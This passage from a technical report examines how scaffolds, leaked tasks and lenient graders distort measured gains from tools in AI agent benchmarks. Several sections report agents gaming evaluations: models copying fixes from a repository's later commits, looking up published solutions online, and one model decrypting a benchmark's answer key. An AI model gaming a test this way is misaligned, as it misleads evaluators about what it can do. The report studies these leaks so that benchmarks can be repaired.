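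Kapoor and colleagues also report results without tools for one benchmark, SciCode, which consists of 65 scientific programming problems. Nine model configurations attempted the problems both with a plain prompt and with a scaffold that provided Python and a Wikipedia search. Three configurations solved more problems with tools, four solved fewer and two solved the same number. In total, the nine configurations solved 22 problems without tools and 19 with them, and the runs with tools cost 12 to 66 times as much. With such low counts, the difference could be due to chance, but the scaffold clearly produced no large gain. The leaderboard tested only one scaffold that provided Python and a search tool, so these tools might still help with the problems in a different scaffold.

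### Three models under three scaffolds

To compare the influence of scaffolds with that of models, Zhang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 under the minimal, improved and full scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice for each combination. The table gives the average of the two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
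| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

With B(M, H) again standing for a model's score under a scaffold, the scaffold variance of a model is the variance along its row, and the model variance of a scaffold is the variance down its column:

$$\mathrm{HV}(M)=\mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)] \qquad \mathrm{MV}(H)=\mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)]$$

The scaffold variance averages 18.48 squared percentage points and the model variance 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under a fixed scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. More computation doesn't seem to explain the scaffold's effect, since all three models used fewer tokens under the full scaffold than under the minimal one. GPT-5.4 used about half as many tokens and cost less under the full scaffold, though the other two models cost more.

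The scaffold effect is probably real, because every model improved at both steps. The ratio is much less informative, because Zhang and colleagues chose the models for their nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and deliberately chose scaffolds that differed. They restrict their thesis to models of comparable ability, but the variance between such models is bound to be small. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower under every scaffold, the scaffold variance would be the same, but the ratio would be 0.18.

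Their evidence from SWE-bench Pro has a similar weakness. They compare the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models under one scaffold with the 9.5-point difference that changing the scaffold made to Claude Opus 4.5's score. Picking the six leading models guarantees that their scores are close.

The model variance is also subject to sampling error. If the three models were equally good and any two of them had different results on d of the 100 tasks, chance in the selection of tasks would produce an average model variance of about d/3. Disagreement on seven tasks would be enough to produce the observed 2.37. In Huang's replay of recorded GPT-5 runs, two runs of the same model had different results on about 13% of tasks, and different models should disagree at least as often. The observed model variance is therefore no larger than chance would produce, and a ratio that divides by it could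 have been several times higher or lower with another 100 tasks. Chance also inflates the scaffold variance, but probably by only a few of its 18 squared points.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the ratio was high in both runs, at 8.7 and 6.8. But both runs used the same 100 tasks, so repeating the run can't show whether those tasks were unrepresentative. The second run also adds little information because it never differed from the first by more than one solved task in any combination. Two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by about three solved tasks if they varied as much as those in Huang's replay.

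The experiment also produced six reversals, in which two models swapped places when the scaffold changed, out of nine comparisons. Six is the maximum that three models and three scaffolds allow, but the expected number would have been 4.5 even if coin tosses had decided the order of each pair under each scaffold. Models too close to rank would be expected to produce such reversals, so they are weak evidence that particular models suit particular scaffolds.

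### Dividing the variance into parts

A single ratio also mixes up two effects of the scaffold. It can raise or lower all models' scores together, or it can suit some models better than others, which statisticians call an interaction. Wang and colleagues separate them by writing the score of model m under scaffold h in run s as

$$y_{mhs}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mhs}$$

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and β_h is the same for the scaffold. The interaction γ_mh is whatever remains of the pair's average after adding those three together, and ε_mhs is the deviation of one run from that average. If every model runs under every scaffold equally often, the squares of the four deviations add up exactly to the total variation in scores. With SS for the sum of squares of each part and N for the number of scores, Wang and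 colleagues prove that

$$\overline{\mathrm{HV}}=\frac{SS_H+SS_{MH}}{N} \qquad \overline{\mathrm{MV}}=\frac{SS_M+SS_{MH}}{N}$$

The interaction counts towards both averages, so a strong interaction moves the ratio closer to one. Whether the ratio is above or below one depends only on which main effect is larger.

The table compares the shares that Wang and colleagues found in their experiment with those that the same formula gives for Zhang and colleagues' scores.

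| Source of variation | Three coding scaffolds, three models | Five medical-task scaffolds, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3% | 58% |
| Scaffold | 87% | 12% |
| Interaction | 9% | 12% |
| Repeated runs | 1% | 18% |

The two experiments reach nearly opposite results, and the choice of models and scaffolds can explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used five open models that differed considerably in ability, and scaffolds that people use in practice, none of them deliberately bare. Their ratio of scaffold variance to model variance ranges from 0.18 on calculation to 0.64 on patient histories. But when they included only three of the five models, the ratio on patient histories rose to 1.45. So even with the same tasks and scaffolds, whether the scaffold or the model matters more can depend on which models are in the sample, and there is no general share of agent performance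 that can be attributed to the scaffold.

No scaffold was best throughout, and the best scaffold's lead over the runner-up clearly exceeded the uncertainty from the choice of tasks in only two of 20 combinations of model and task type. Wang and colleagues also cite controlled comparisons by others with differing results. Accuracy gaps were as large as 28 points on GAIA but small on terminal coding, where the scaffolds differed mainly in cost.

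When researchers measure the gain from tools, the size of the scaffold effect in points matters more than its share of the variance. GLM-5.1's measured gain would be 13 points larger with the full scaffold than with the minimal one, regardless of its score without tools or the scores of other models.

### Reliable rankings and unreliable gains

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines what existing leaderboards can establish, using 22 benchmarks that include the nine from the Princeton leaderboard. It measures reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the differences in scores would persist under new conditions of the same kind. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold), but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models, depending on the benchmark.

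For a benchmark with t tasks and q scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{V_{\text{model}\times\text{task}}}{t}+\dfrac{V_{\text{model}\times\text{scaffold}}}{q}+\dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{t\,q}}$$

The numerator is the variance of lasting differences between models. The remaining terms in the denominator are the variance from how well particular models suit particular tasks, the variance from how well they suit particular scaffolds, and the residual variance. Adding tasks shrinks the task and residual terms but not the scaffold term, which only more scaffolds can reduce. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. The exact figures are uncertain because each benchmark on the Princeton leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds from which to estimate the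 scaffold term.

This formula omits the scaffold's main effect, because raising every model's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. But it affects the measured tool gain, because the no-tool arm runs without that scaffold. A leaderboard can therefore rank models very reliably even if its scaffold makes every model's tool gain ten points too low.

### When the scaffold does the work

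A scaffold can also do the task itself. In ComtradeBench, an agent has to collect trade records from a simulated data service. It must fetch every page, retry when the service fails, remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the result. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that the benchmark's original scaffold did all of this automatically. Two leading models, one from the Kimi family and one from the Claude family, both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

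The researchers then gave these decisions to the model and replaced the original grader, which had checked the form of the submission instead of the records. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) to zero (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B), where 1 is perfect. The differences appeared only when the researchers changed both the scaffold and the grader. A score of zero under the new scaffold is hard to interpret, though, because the model also has to write out the whole cleaned set of records, and a weak model may handle the faults sensibly but fail at the copying.

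Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude that a score supports a claim about a model only if the scaffold leaves the model to make the decisions the benchmark is supposed to test. The same condition applies to measured gains from tools. A model without access to the data service would presumably score close to zero on ComtradeBench, so a comparison using the original scaffold would show a very large gain, but a short script could have achieved nearly all of it. An evaluator can check for this problem by running the scaffold with a simple script in place of the model.

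ComtradeBench is an extreme case, and its creators audited their own work. The same researchers found that the choice of scaffold also affects scores on tau-bench, which leaves more to the model. Switching among its four supplied scaffolds changed one model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### STeP on WebArena

When a scaffold does part of the work, its developers may have written that part specifically for the benchmark's tasks. *AI Agents That Matter* describes STeP, an agent that led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024 by solving 35.8% of tasks. That was more than double the score of the best baseline agent in the WebArena paper and over ten percentage points ahead of the next-best agent.

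STeP contains hand-written procedures for tasks in the WebArena benchmark. For example, several tasks require opening a user's profile on a copy of Reddit, and STeP's procedure adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. An agent without this procedure would have to find the profile page itself. The shortcut works as long as the site keeps the same address format, but real websites change, and one task may depend on dozens of such procedures. If each of 24 procedures had an independent 2% chance of failing, at least one would fail 38% of the time.

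WebArena can't detect this weakness because its copies of the websites never change and it has no holdout. The Princeton group doesn't accuse STeP's developers of cheating. The developers set out to build reusable procedures for tasks known in advance, and the design makes sense for that purpose. But the leaderboard score misleads people who take it as an estimate of how well the agent would do on other websites.

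This kind of fitting inflates the measured gain from tools, because a single prompt without tools has far fewer places to store a shortcut. In the invented example, suppose 10 of the 50 tasks solved with tools depend on procedures written for those tasks. On new tasks of equal difficulty, the model with tools would solve about 40, and the gain would be 10 points instead of 20. Small benchmarks are especially vulnerable because a scaffold could in principle contain a table of all the answers, whereas a model trained on the tasks may not have memorized them.

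### What a holdout has to hold out

New tasks of the same kind would not have exposed STeP's shortcut either if they had used the same copy of Reddit. What a holdout must contain depends on how general the agent is meant to be. The Princeton group distinguished four levels of generality and counted how many of 17 agent benchmarks had a holdout suited to their level.

| What the agent should be able to do | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
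|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as US school arithmetic | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task as conditions change, such as booking flights on a site that gets redesigned | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Kinds of task that developers haven't seen | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in different domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

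Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, even counting those whose makers had only said they planned one. Seven had no holdout and no stated plan for one. The group often had to guess which level a benchmark's makers had in mind, so some of the classifications are debatable. The survey dates from July 2024 and doesn't cover newer benchmarks.

If WebArena tests particular tasks on particular sites, its holdout should contain redesigned versions of those sites. If it tests web browsing in general, as its emphasis on varied tasks suggests, the holdout should contain unfamiliar tasks, preferably on unfamiliar sites. STeP's hand-written procedures would be useless for unfamiliar tasks, and the Princeton group expects that STeP's score would drop drastically.

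### Scaffolds that software writes

Developers can now fit scaffolds to a benchmark automatically. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on disclosing the harness, list several recent results on Terminal-Bench 2, the second version of the command-line benchmark. Agentic Harness Engineering, an automatic method that repeatedly revises a coding agent's scaffold, raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model. Another automatic method, Meta-Harness, searches for better scaffold code and reached 76.4%. For comparison, the software company LangChain raised a fixed model's score from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing its prompts, the software between model and tools, and the checks on its work.

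An automatic search can try many more scaffolds than a person could. If it evaluates them on the same tasks used for the final score, that score can be inflated in two ways, even if no one looks at the answers. First, the winning scaffold's score is partly luck. Suppose a search tries ten equally good scaffolds on 100 tasks, and any two of them have different results on 13 tasks. The best of the ten would then score about four points above their true average. Second, the search may find real improvements that work only on those tasks, such as instructions for a program that several of the tasks use.

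Developers can defend such methods by showing that the scaffold also works elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that Agentic Harness Engineering produces scaffolds that transfer to models from other families. Such transfer is good evidence against one kind of fit, in which the scaffold merely compensates for the habits of a single model. This concern is real, since LangChain's scaffold scored lower with a different model from the one its developers had tuned it for.

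Transfer between models is much weaker evidence against fitting to the benchmark, because an instruction that reveals how to solve a particular task will help any model that can read it. STeP's shortcut to a user's profile, for example, would also transfer between models. Testing a frozen scaffold on a different benchmark is more informative, and the less the new tasks resemble the old ones, the broader the claim the result supports. If both benchmarks consist of bug repairs in popular Python repositories, success on the second is little evidence that the scaffold would help with office work in a browser.

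### Test tasks among the worked examples

A scaffold can also overlap with a test by accident. The official code for tau-bench includes a scaffold that puts worked examples of customer-service conversations into the model's prompt. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 using it to test several models on the airline tasks. They later had a language model search the records of the runs for suspicious behaviour, and discovered that the file of examples contained tasks from the test. They discarded all results from that scaffold.

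The scores alone would not have revealed the problem, because worked examples are supposed to raise scores. If the no-tool arm had no examples, any increase caused by the overlap would have been counted as part of the gain from tools. The benchmark's own makers supplied the file, so using official code does not rule out this problem. A secret holdout would have prevented it, because nobody could have copied its tasks into the examples. When the test tasks are public, an evaluator can at least compare them with the scaffold's text before paying for any runs.

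### Whether users get the gain

One objection is that people use agents, not bare models, so a better scaffold is a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployment and object only to crediting the model with the gain. The deployment gain is real as long as users get the same scaffold and have similar tasks. A company that looks up customers on the same internal website every day could benefit from a shortcut like STeP's for years. It would need a set of new lookups on that site held out for testing, and some way to notice when the site changes.

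The objection fails for a buyer who plans to use the model with a different scaffold, or whose tasks differ from the benchmark's in ways that affect whether the shortcuts work. It fails for every user when the improvement comes from prompt examples that include test tasks and their solutions, because no user's task will come with its own solution in the prompt.

An improvement that reaches users may still not come from tools. Self-checks, written plans and repeated attempts can also help a model without tools. In the invented example, suppose the tool arm's scaffold includes a self-check that would raise the no-tool arm from 30 tasks to 36 if it were added there. The tools and the rest of their scaffold then account for 14 of the 20 points. To correct for this, the evaluator has to give the no-tool arm its own scaffold, with every part that can work without tools. Running every model under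 one fixed scaffold wouldn't be enough, because the no-tool arm would still lack the check.

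## Leaked tasks and answers in agent benchmarks

Tau-bench's file of worked examples put test tasks straight into the prompt. Tasks and answers can also reach a model by routes that don't involve the scaffold's text:

- In training, the model may have read the task, its fix or a discussion of it. SWE-bench Verified is very exposed, because its repositories are public and popular and, according to Brand and Denain, half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier.
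- The test environment may contain the answer. A code repository comes with its version history, and if nobody has trimmed that history it can include later commits (saved changes to the code), among them the fix itself.
- A web search during the test may turn up the answer, for example on the page where the project's developers published their fix or on a site that hosts the benchmark.

Answers in the environment or on the web can help only the tool arm, since the no-tool arm can't open a file or a web page. Choosing tasks newer than the model doesn't prevent this because, as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out, the agent reads the answer during the test. By contrast, a model can use what it remembers from training in both arms.

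### Leaks can raise or lower the measured gain

Suppose the model's true scores in the invented example are 30% without tools and 50% with them, but it has also memorised a random 40% of the tasks and solves all of those with or without tools. It still solves 30% of the remaining tasks without tools and 50% with them, so its scores become 58% and 70%, and the measured gain is 12 points instead of 20.

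Now suppose the model has memorised nothing, but search turns up the answers to a random 20% of the tasks. The no-tool score stays at 30. With tools, the model solves those 20 tasks and half of the other 80, so it scores 60 and the measured gain is 30 points.

Let m be the share of memorised tasks, a the share whose answers the tool arm can find, and S₁ the true score with tools. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)\,\big[\Delta + a\,(1-S_1)\big]$$

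Memorised tasks shrink the measured gain from tools because the model solves them with or without tools. Leaked answers enlarge it, but only on tasks that the model with tools would otherwise have failed. If both leaks occur, the model scores 58 without tools and 76 with them. This 18-point gain looks about right, although both scores are more than 25 points too high.

The formula assumes that memory works equally well in both arms, and it may not. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the ten leading systems consistently failed although the models had probably seen the fixes in training. In 16 of them, the agents had looked for the bug in the wrong place. A model that remembers a fix but not where it belongs needs a shell to find the file. If the no-tool arm could use its memory on only half of the 40 memorised tasks, it would score 44, compared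 with 70 with tools, and memorisation would raise the measured gain to 26 points.

Memory can also replace some use of the shell, because a model that already knows a file's path has less need to search for it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files outside it. Since models can guess many paths without having seen the task, as they did for the outside files, only the excess over 53% is evidence of a leak.

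### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an automated search for signs that models had memorized the benchmark's tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the official fix and the tests. It then questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their replies. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained beyond what was in the prompt. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

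All three models reproduced fixes or task text. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of one Django task description and produced the exact condition that the official fix added to a login function. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind an Astropy bug and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and returned details of the description and the new pattern for valid usernames.

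This shows that the models had seen these tasks or fixes in training, but not that they needed the memory to solve them. The Django description already explains that the login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and a competent programmer would write almost the same line. The procedure also differed greatly from a normal run because a questioner who had the answer spent 15 turns trying to draw it out of the model. But a model that can't recite a fix may still have learned something useful from it. OpenAI published examples but no count of the tasks each model could reproduce, so the probe can't give a value for m.

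Another Django task is better evidence that recall affected a result. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't in the description and could hardly be guessed from it. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code might predate it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If it solved all of them from memory, recall added 6.2 points to its score, but OpenAI doesn't show that it did.

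Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come closer to measuring how often models have already seen benchmark tasks. They gave models a task's identifier and a small part of its description, then revealed more in stages while human experts checked the models' answers for details that hadn't yet been revealed. Every model they tested showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18%. The lower figure may better indicate how often memory could supply a solution, because a model that recalls only a file name still has to work out most of the fix.

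Exposure to leaked test items doesn't always raise a model's score, even when the answers are short. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found leaked items in six multiple-choice tests, at rates from 1% to 47%. Models did significantly better on the leaked items in two of the tests, ARC and HellaSwag, but the leaks in MMLU made little difference.

Comparing agents' repairs with the official ones is easier than questioning the models, but it gives weaker evidence about leakage. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, found that 44 of 204 successful repairs shared no line with the official fix. Another 102 had partial or no structural overlap with it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a model can remember how developers fixed a bug and write the repair differently. A close match is also ambiguous if the fix is one line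 long.

### How much memory adds to the score

Chen and colleagues also tested agents on repositories altered to look unfamiliar. Their software sits between the agent and the code and translates names in both directions, so Django's `QuerySet` might appear to the agent as `LedgerSuite`. It also rewords the task, reorders functions and rewrites the code around the bug without changing its behavior. The bug and the tests stay the same.

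| Model | Original repository | Disguised repository | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

Gemini's 14.4-point drop is atypical because that model ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure. Changing only the names lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the task lowered them by at most two.

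For the two models whose behaviour Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions were for finding and reading code. On one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same repair. It had evidently needed much less work in the shell when the task was familiar. The experiment didn't test models without tools, so we can't tell how the disguise would change the gain from tools. A model that couldn't explore the code might well lose more from the disguise than one that could.

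The drop can also have causes other than leaked answers. Renaming everything in Django would slow down a programmer who knows it well, and that knowledge is a legitimate skill. `LedgerSuite` is also a worse name for a set of database queries, which would hinder even a newcomer. To check whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise.

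That is 19 tasks each time. If the disguise had reduced successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the score would have fallen by only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a change that small. The action counts are more convincing. They rose by 8% on the new tasks and 76% on the old ones, so the disguise clearly disrupted work on the old tasks more.

Wu and colleagues rescored existing SWE-bench Verified results after removing tasks that models had probably seen. They first tested whether a model could complete distinctive lines from a repository, which would suggest that the repository was in its training data. They then checked whether the task's fix was still in the code when the model's training data ended. These checks flagged 326 of the 500 tasks for Claude 4 models. Without the flagged tasks, the scores of the ten leading systems were 5 to 12% lower in relative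 terms, or 6.4 points on average.

Part of that fall occurs because the unflagged tasks are harder. Tasks that annotators expected to take one to four hours make up 14% of the unflagged tasks but only 5% of the flagged ones. Weighting the unflagged results to match the difficulty of the full benchmark shrinks the average fall from 6.4 points to 3.3. The remaining fall may partly reflect differences in difficulty that the time estimates miss. It may also understate the leak, because a model can read about a fix in an online discussion even if the code has since changed.

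The relative drop shrank from 42.5% for 2023 systems to 5.2% for 2025 systems. Better models can solve more of the tasks without having seen the fix, so they gain less from memorization.

### Later commits in the repository's history

To set up a bug-fixing task, the benchmark's makers return the repository's files to their state just before the fix. But git, the standard program for tracking code versions, may still store all the later changes. If it does, an agent can find the fix with ordinary commands for viewing the code's history.

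*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, working on a Django bug, searched the commit history and found the fix. The model noted that the fix wasn't yet in the code and that it needed to implement it, then wrote an identical one, including the developers' comments.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. They ran 17 models in the official environments, then again with the later commits removed and the working files unchanged. The table shows six of the models.

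| Model | Later commits present | Later commits removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | 1.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 points |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the last two differences could be due to chance. The larger differences changed the order of the models. Opus 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro with the later commits present and lower without them.

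The size of this leak depends on how the model uses the commit history, which a prompt can change. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to read the history before editing any file, its score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Without that instruction and with the later commits removed, it scored 49.7%. They didn't test the instruction with the later commits removed, so the older history may have contributed to the gain. But an evaluator who had included that instruction for good engineering reasons would have measured a much larger gain from tools.

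A partial clean-up can leave answers exposed. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the software for SWE-bench Multilingual's environments removed later commits only from Python repositories. For other languages, it cut the link to the online repository but left the local history in place. After *Claw-SWE-Bench* removed the remaining later commits, none of eight models scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0.

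OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified because its memory probe found fewer and milder cases of memorization in Pro, and no model recalled a complete fix. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 because of faulty tasks (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the commit history (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*). OpenAI's probe couldn't have found this leak because it didn't give the models access to the environment.

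### Answers found on the web

In late 2025, models seemed to look up answers online only rarely. CAISI searched its old test records for such cases with a language model and had people confirm the ones it found. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 and o3 had found published solutions and submitted the secret strings in them. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had read newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI estimated that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified succeeded this way.

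Newer models use leaked answers far more often. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that Cursor, a code editor company, had an auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. In 57% of the runs, Opus found the published fix or the repaired file online, and in 9% it took the fix from the repository's history. When Cursor sealed the history and cut off nearly all internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

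The auditor judged that 63% of Opus's successes, or 55% of all tasks, came from retrieving the fix. Yet cutting off the internet lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. Counting lookups would therefore greatly overstate how much they inflate a score. Even the 14 points may be slightly too high, because the cutoff also removes documentation that a programmer could fairly consult.

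Jain found a gap of less than one point for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, while Gupta and colleagues found 6.9 points from the history alone. The two groups used different scaffolds, and Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt. Gupta and colleagues' prompts push models to use tools heavily, so Opus 4.6 may have looked at the history more often.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gap for Opus 4.8 grew from about four points at medium effort to nine at maximum effort. An agent with a larger budget has more time to find leaked answers, so some of the apparent benefit of a larger budget may come from leaks.

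*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that compare a model's scores with and without a tool and also record leaks. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for web research, scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions. With search, it found a page containing both the question and its answer for 507 of the 2,089 questions, and got about 95% of those right.

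The agent scored about 85% on the questions without a leaked answer. If questions with and without leaked answers were equally hard without search, the leaks account for about 2.5 of the 15 points that search added. But the questions with leaked answers may have been harder, since an agent that struggles with a question searches for longer and has more chances to find the answer. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% across their six benchmarks. That maximum comes from a set of 149 questions in which the agent saw only three leaked answers, which can explain at most two points of it.

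Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks had little room to raise the score. If search only revealed the answers to a random 60% of questions, the formula gives a score of 98.8%, close to the observed 99%. Leakage or chance could explain the whole two-point gain.

Leaks can also have little effect on the score of a test that depends entirely on search. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find online. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 11 answers that a team of agents had reached by unintended means. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, eight answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

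### New tasks may also be harder

Comparing a model's scores on old tasks and on tasks written after its training ended can overstate memorisation if the newer tasks are harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 newer tasks, a drop of almost 30 points. Disguising the old repositories lowered its score by only 11 points. The other 18 points could come from the model still remembering the disguised tasks, but a simpler explanation is that the newer tasks are harder.

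Differences in task difficulty can also hide a leak. Brand and Denain mention a test in which a model did better on issues from after its training cutoff, but the sample was small and the newer issues may have been easier.

An older model can help separate the two explanations if its training ended before both sets of tasks appeared. It can't have memorised either set, so any fall in its score must come from difficulty or chance. Suppose in the invented example the tool arm scores 70 on old tasks and 45 on new ones, while the older model goes from 40 to 35. Subtracting the older model's 5-point fall from the tool arm's 25-point fall leaves 20 points that memorisation might explain. This assumes that the harder tasks lower both models' scores equally, which is doubtful if either score is close to 0 or 100.

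No suitable older model exists for SWE-bench Verified, because half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier, when no language model could have done such tasks. An evaluator can still match old and new tasks by estimated fix time, or disguise both sets, as Chen and colleagues did.

Measuring the tool gain requires running the model with and without tools on both the old and the new tasks. If the score falls only in the runs with tools, that would suggest the model had been finding answers to the old tasks, but the tools could equally be less helpful on the new ones. Rerunning the old tasks in a sealed environment would distinguish between these explanations.

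### What each remedy leaves open

Fresh tasks prevent memorisation only until the next models train on them. Benchmarks such as SWE-rebench therefore keep adding recent issues, but the supply is limited, and scores from different months come from different tasks. Even on a fresh task, an agent with a browser can look up the fix if it is already public.

Tasks that stay private can't leak to a model through training data or search. OpenAI had experts write the tasks for GDPval, its test of professional work, and Cursor draws its benchmark from code that isn't public. Such tasks are expensive, and outsiders can't check them. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark as an example, since GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it but OpenAI disclosed nothing about its contents. Testing a hosted model also means sending the tasks to the company that runs it.

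Some benchmarks are only partly private. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), experts wrote new task descriptions and grading criteria, but the underlying code is public. Releasing test data only on request, as CAISI's parent agency NIST suggests, takes less work. Encryption alone isn't enough to protect answers. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 found the key to BrowseComp's encrypted answers in public code and wrote a program to decrypt them.

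Blocking particular websites is easy, but copies of a benchmark can turn up elsewhere. One of the agents that Cursor audited found a mirror of SWE-bench with the hidden tests and official fixes. Allowing only approved sites is stricter, and Cursor's sealed environment permits connections only to software package registries. Registries can still expose answers, since o3 once used a package manager to install the latest version of a library and then read the repaired code. The environment would also have to block package versions released after the task's date.

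Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents, but someone has to check that collection for answers to the test questions. Valyu, a commercial research agent, appeared to search only restricted sources such as medical journals, yet it encountered leaked answers for 78% of the questions on a test built from journal abstracts and for none on an exam-based test.

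Software can generate different tasks for each run, by making new puzzles from a template or disguising an old repository in a new way, so that a stored answer no longer works. The model may still have learned the template, and a disguise has to change the repository enough to prevent recognition without making the task harder. Chen and colleagues reordered and rewrote only the files that the official fix changes, because doing this to whole repositories would have cost too much.

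Removing later commits from a repository's history has fewer drawbacks than the other remedies, since no programmer fixing the bug at the time could have read them. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed these commits from their environments, but evaluators who downloaded earlier copies still have the leak, as Cursor did. Sealing the environment also doesn't remove answers the model memorised in training, which it can use with or without tools. If 40% of the invented tasks are memorised, an evaluator who blocks every leaked answer will still measure a gain of 12 points when the true gain is 20.

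## Lenient, strict and exploitable success criteria

Even with fresh tasks and a sealed environment, a score counts the work that the grader accepts, which may not be the work that is correct. A strict grader rejects some correct work, a lenient one accepts some wrong work, and many graders do both. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of correct work that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong work that it accepts. Then

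$$\text{observed score} = s\,a + (1-s)\,f$$

If the grader accepts a fraction a of correct solutions and a fraction f of wrong ones in both arms, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by a − f, so equal errors always shrink it. In the invented example, a = 0.9 and f = 0.1 turn the true scores of 30 and 50 into 34 and 50, and the gain falls from 20 points to 16. The tool arm's score is still right because the grader rejects five correct solutions and accepts five wrong ones, so an accurate score doesn't prove that the grader is accurate.

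Unequal errors can push the gain either way. If wrong work passes more often in the tool arm alone, with f = 0.25, that arm scores 57.5 and the measured gain is 23.5 points. With the subscripts 1 and 0 again standing for the arms with and without tools,
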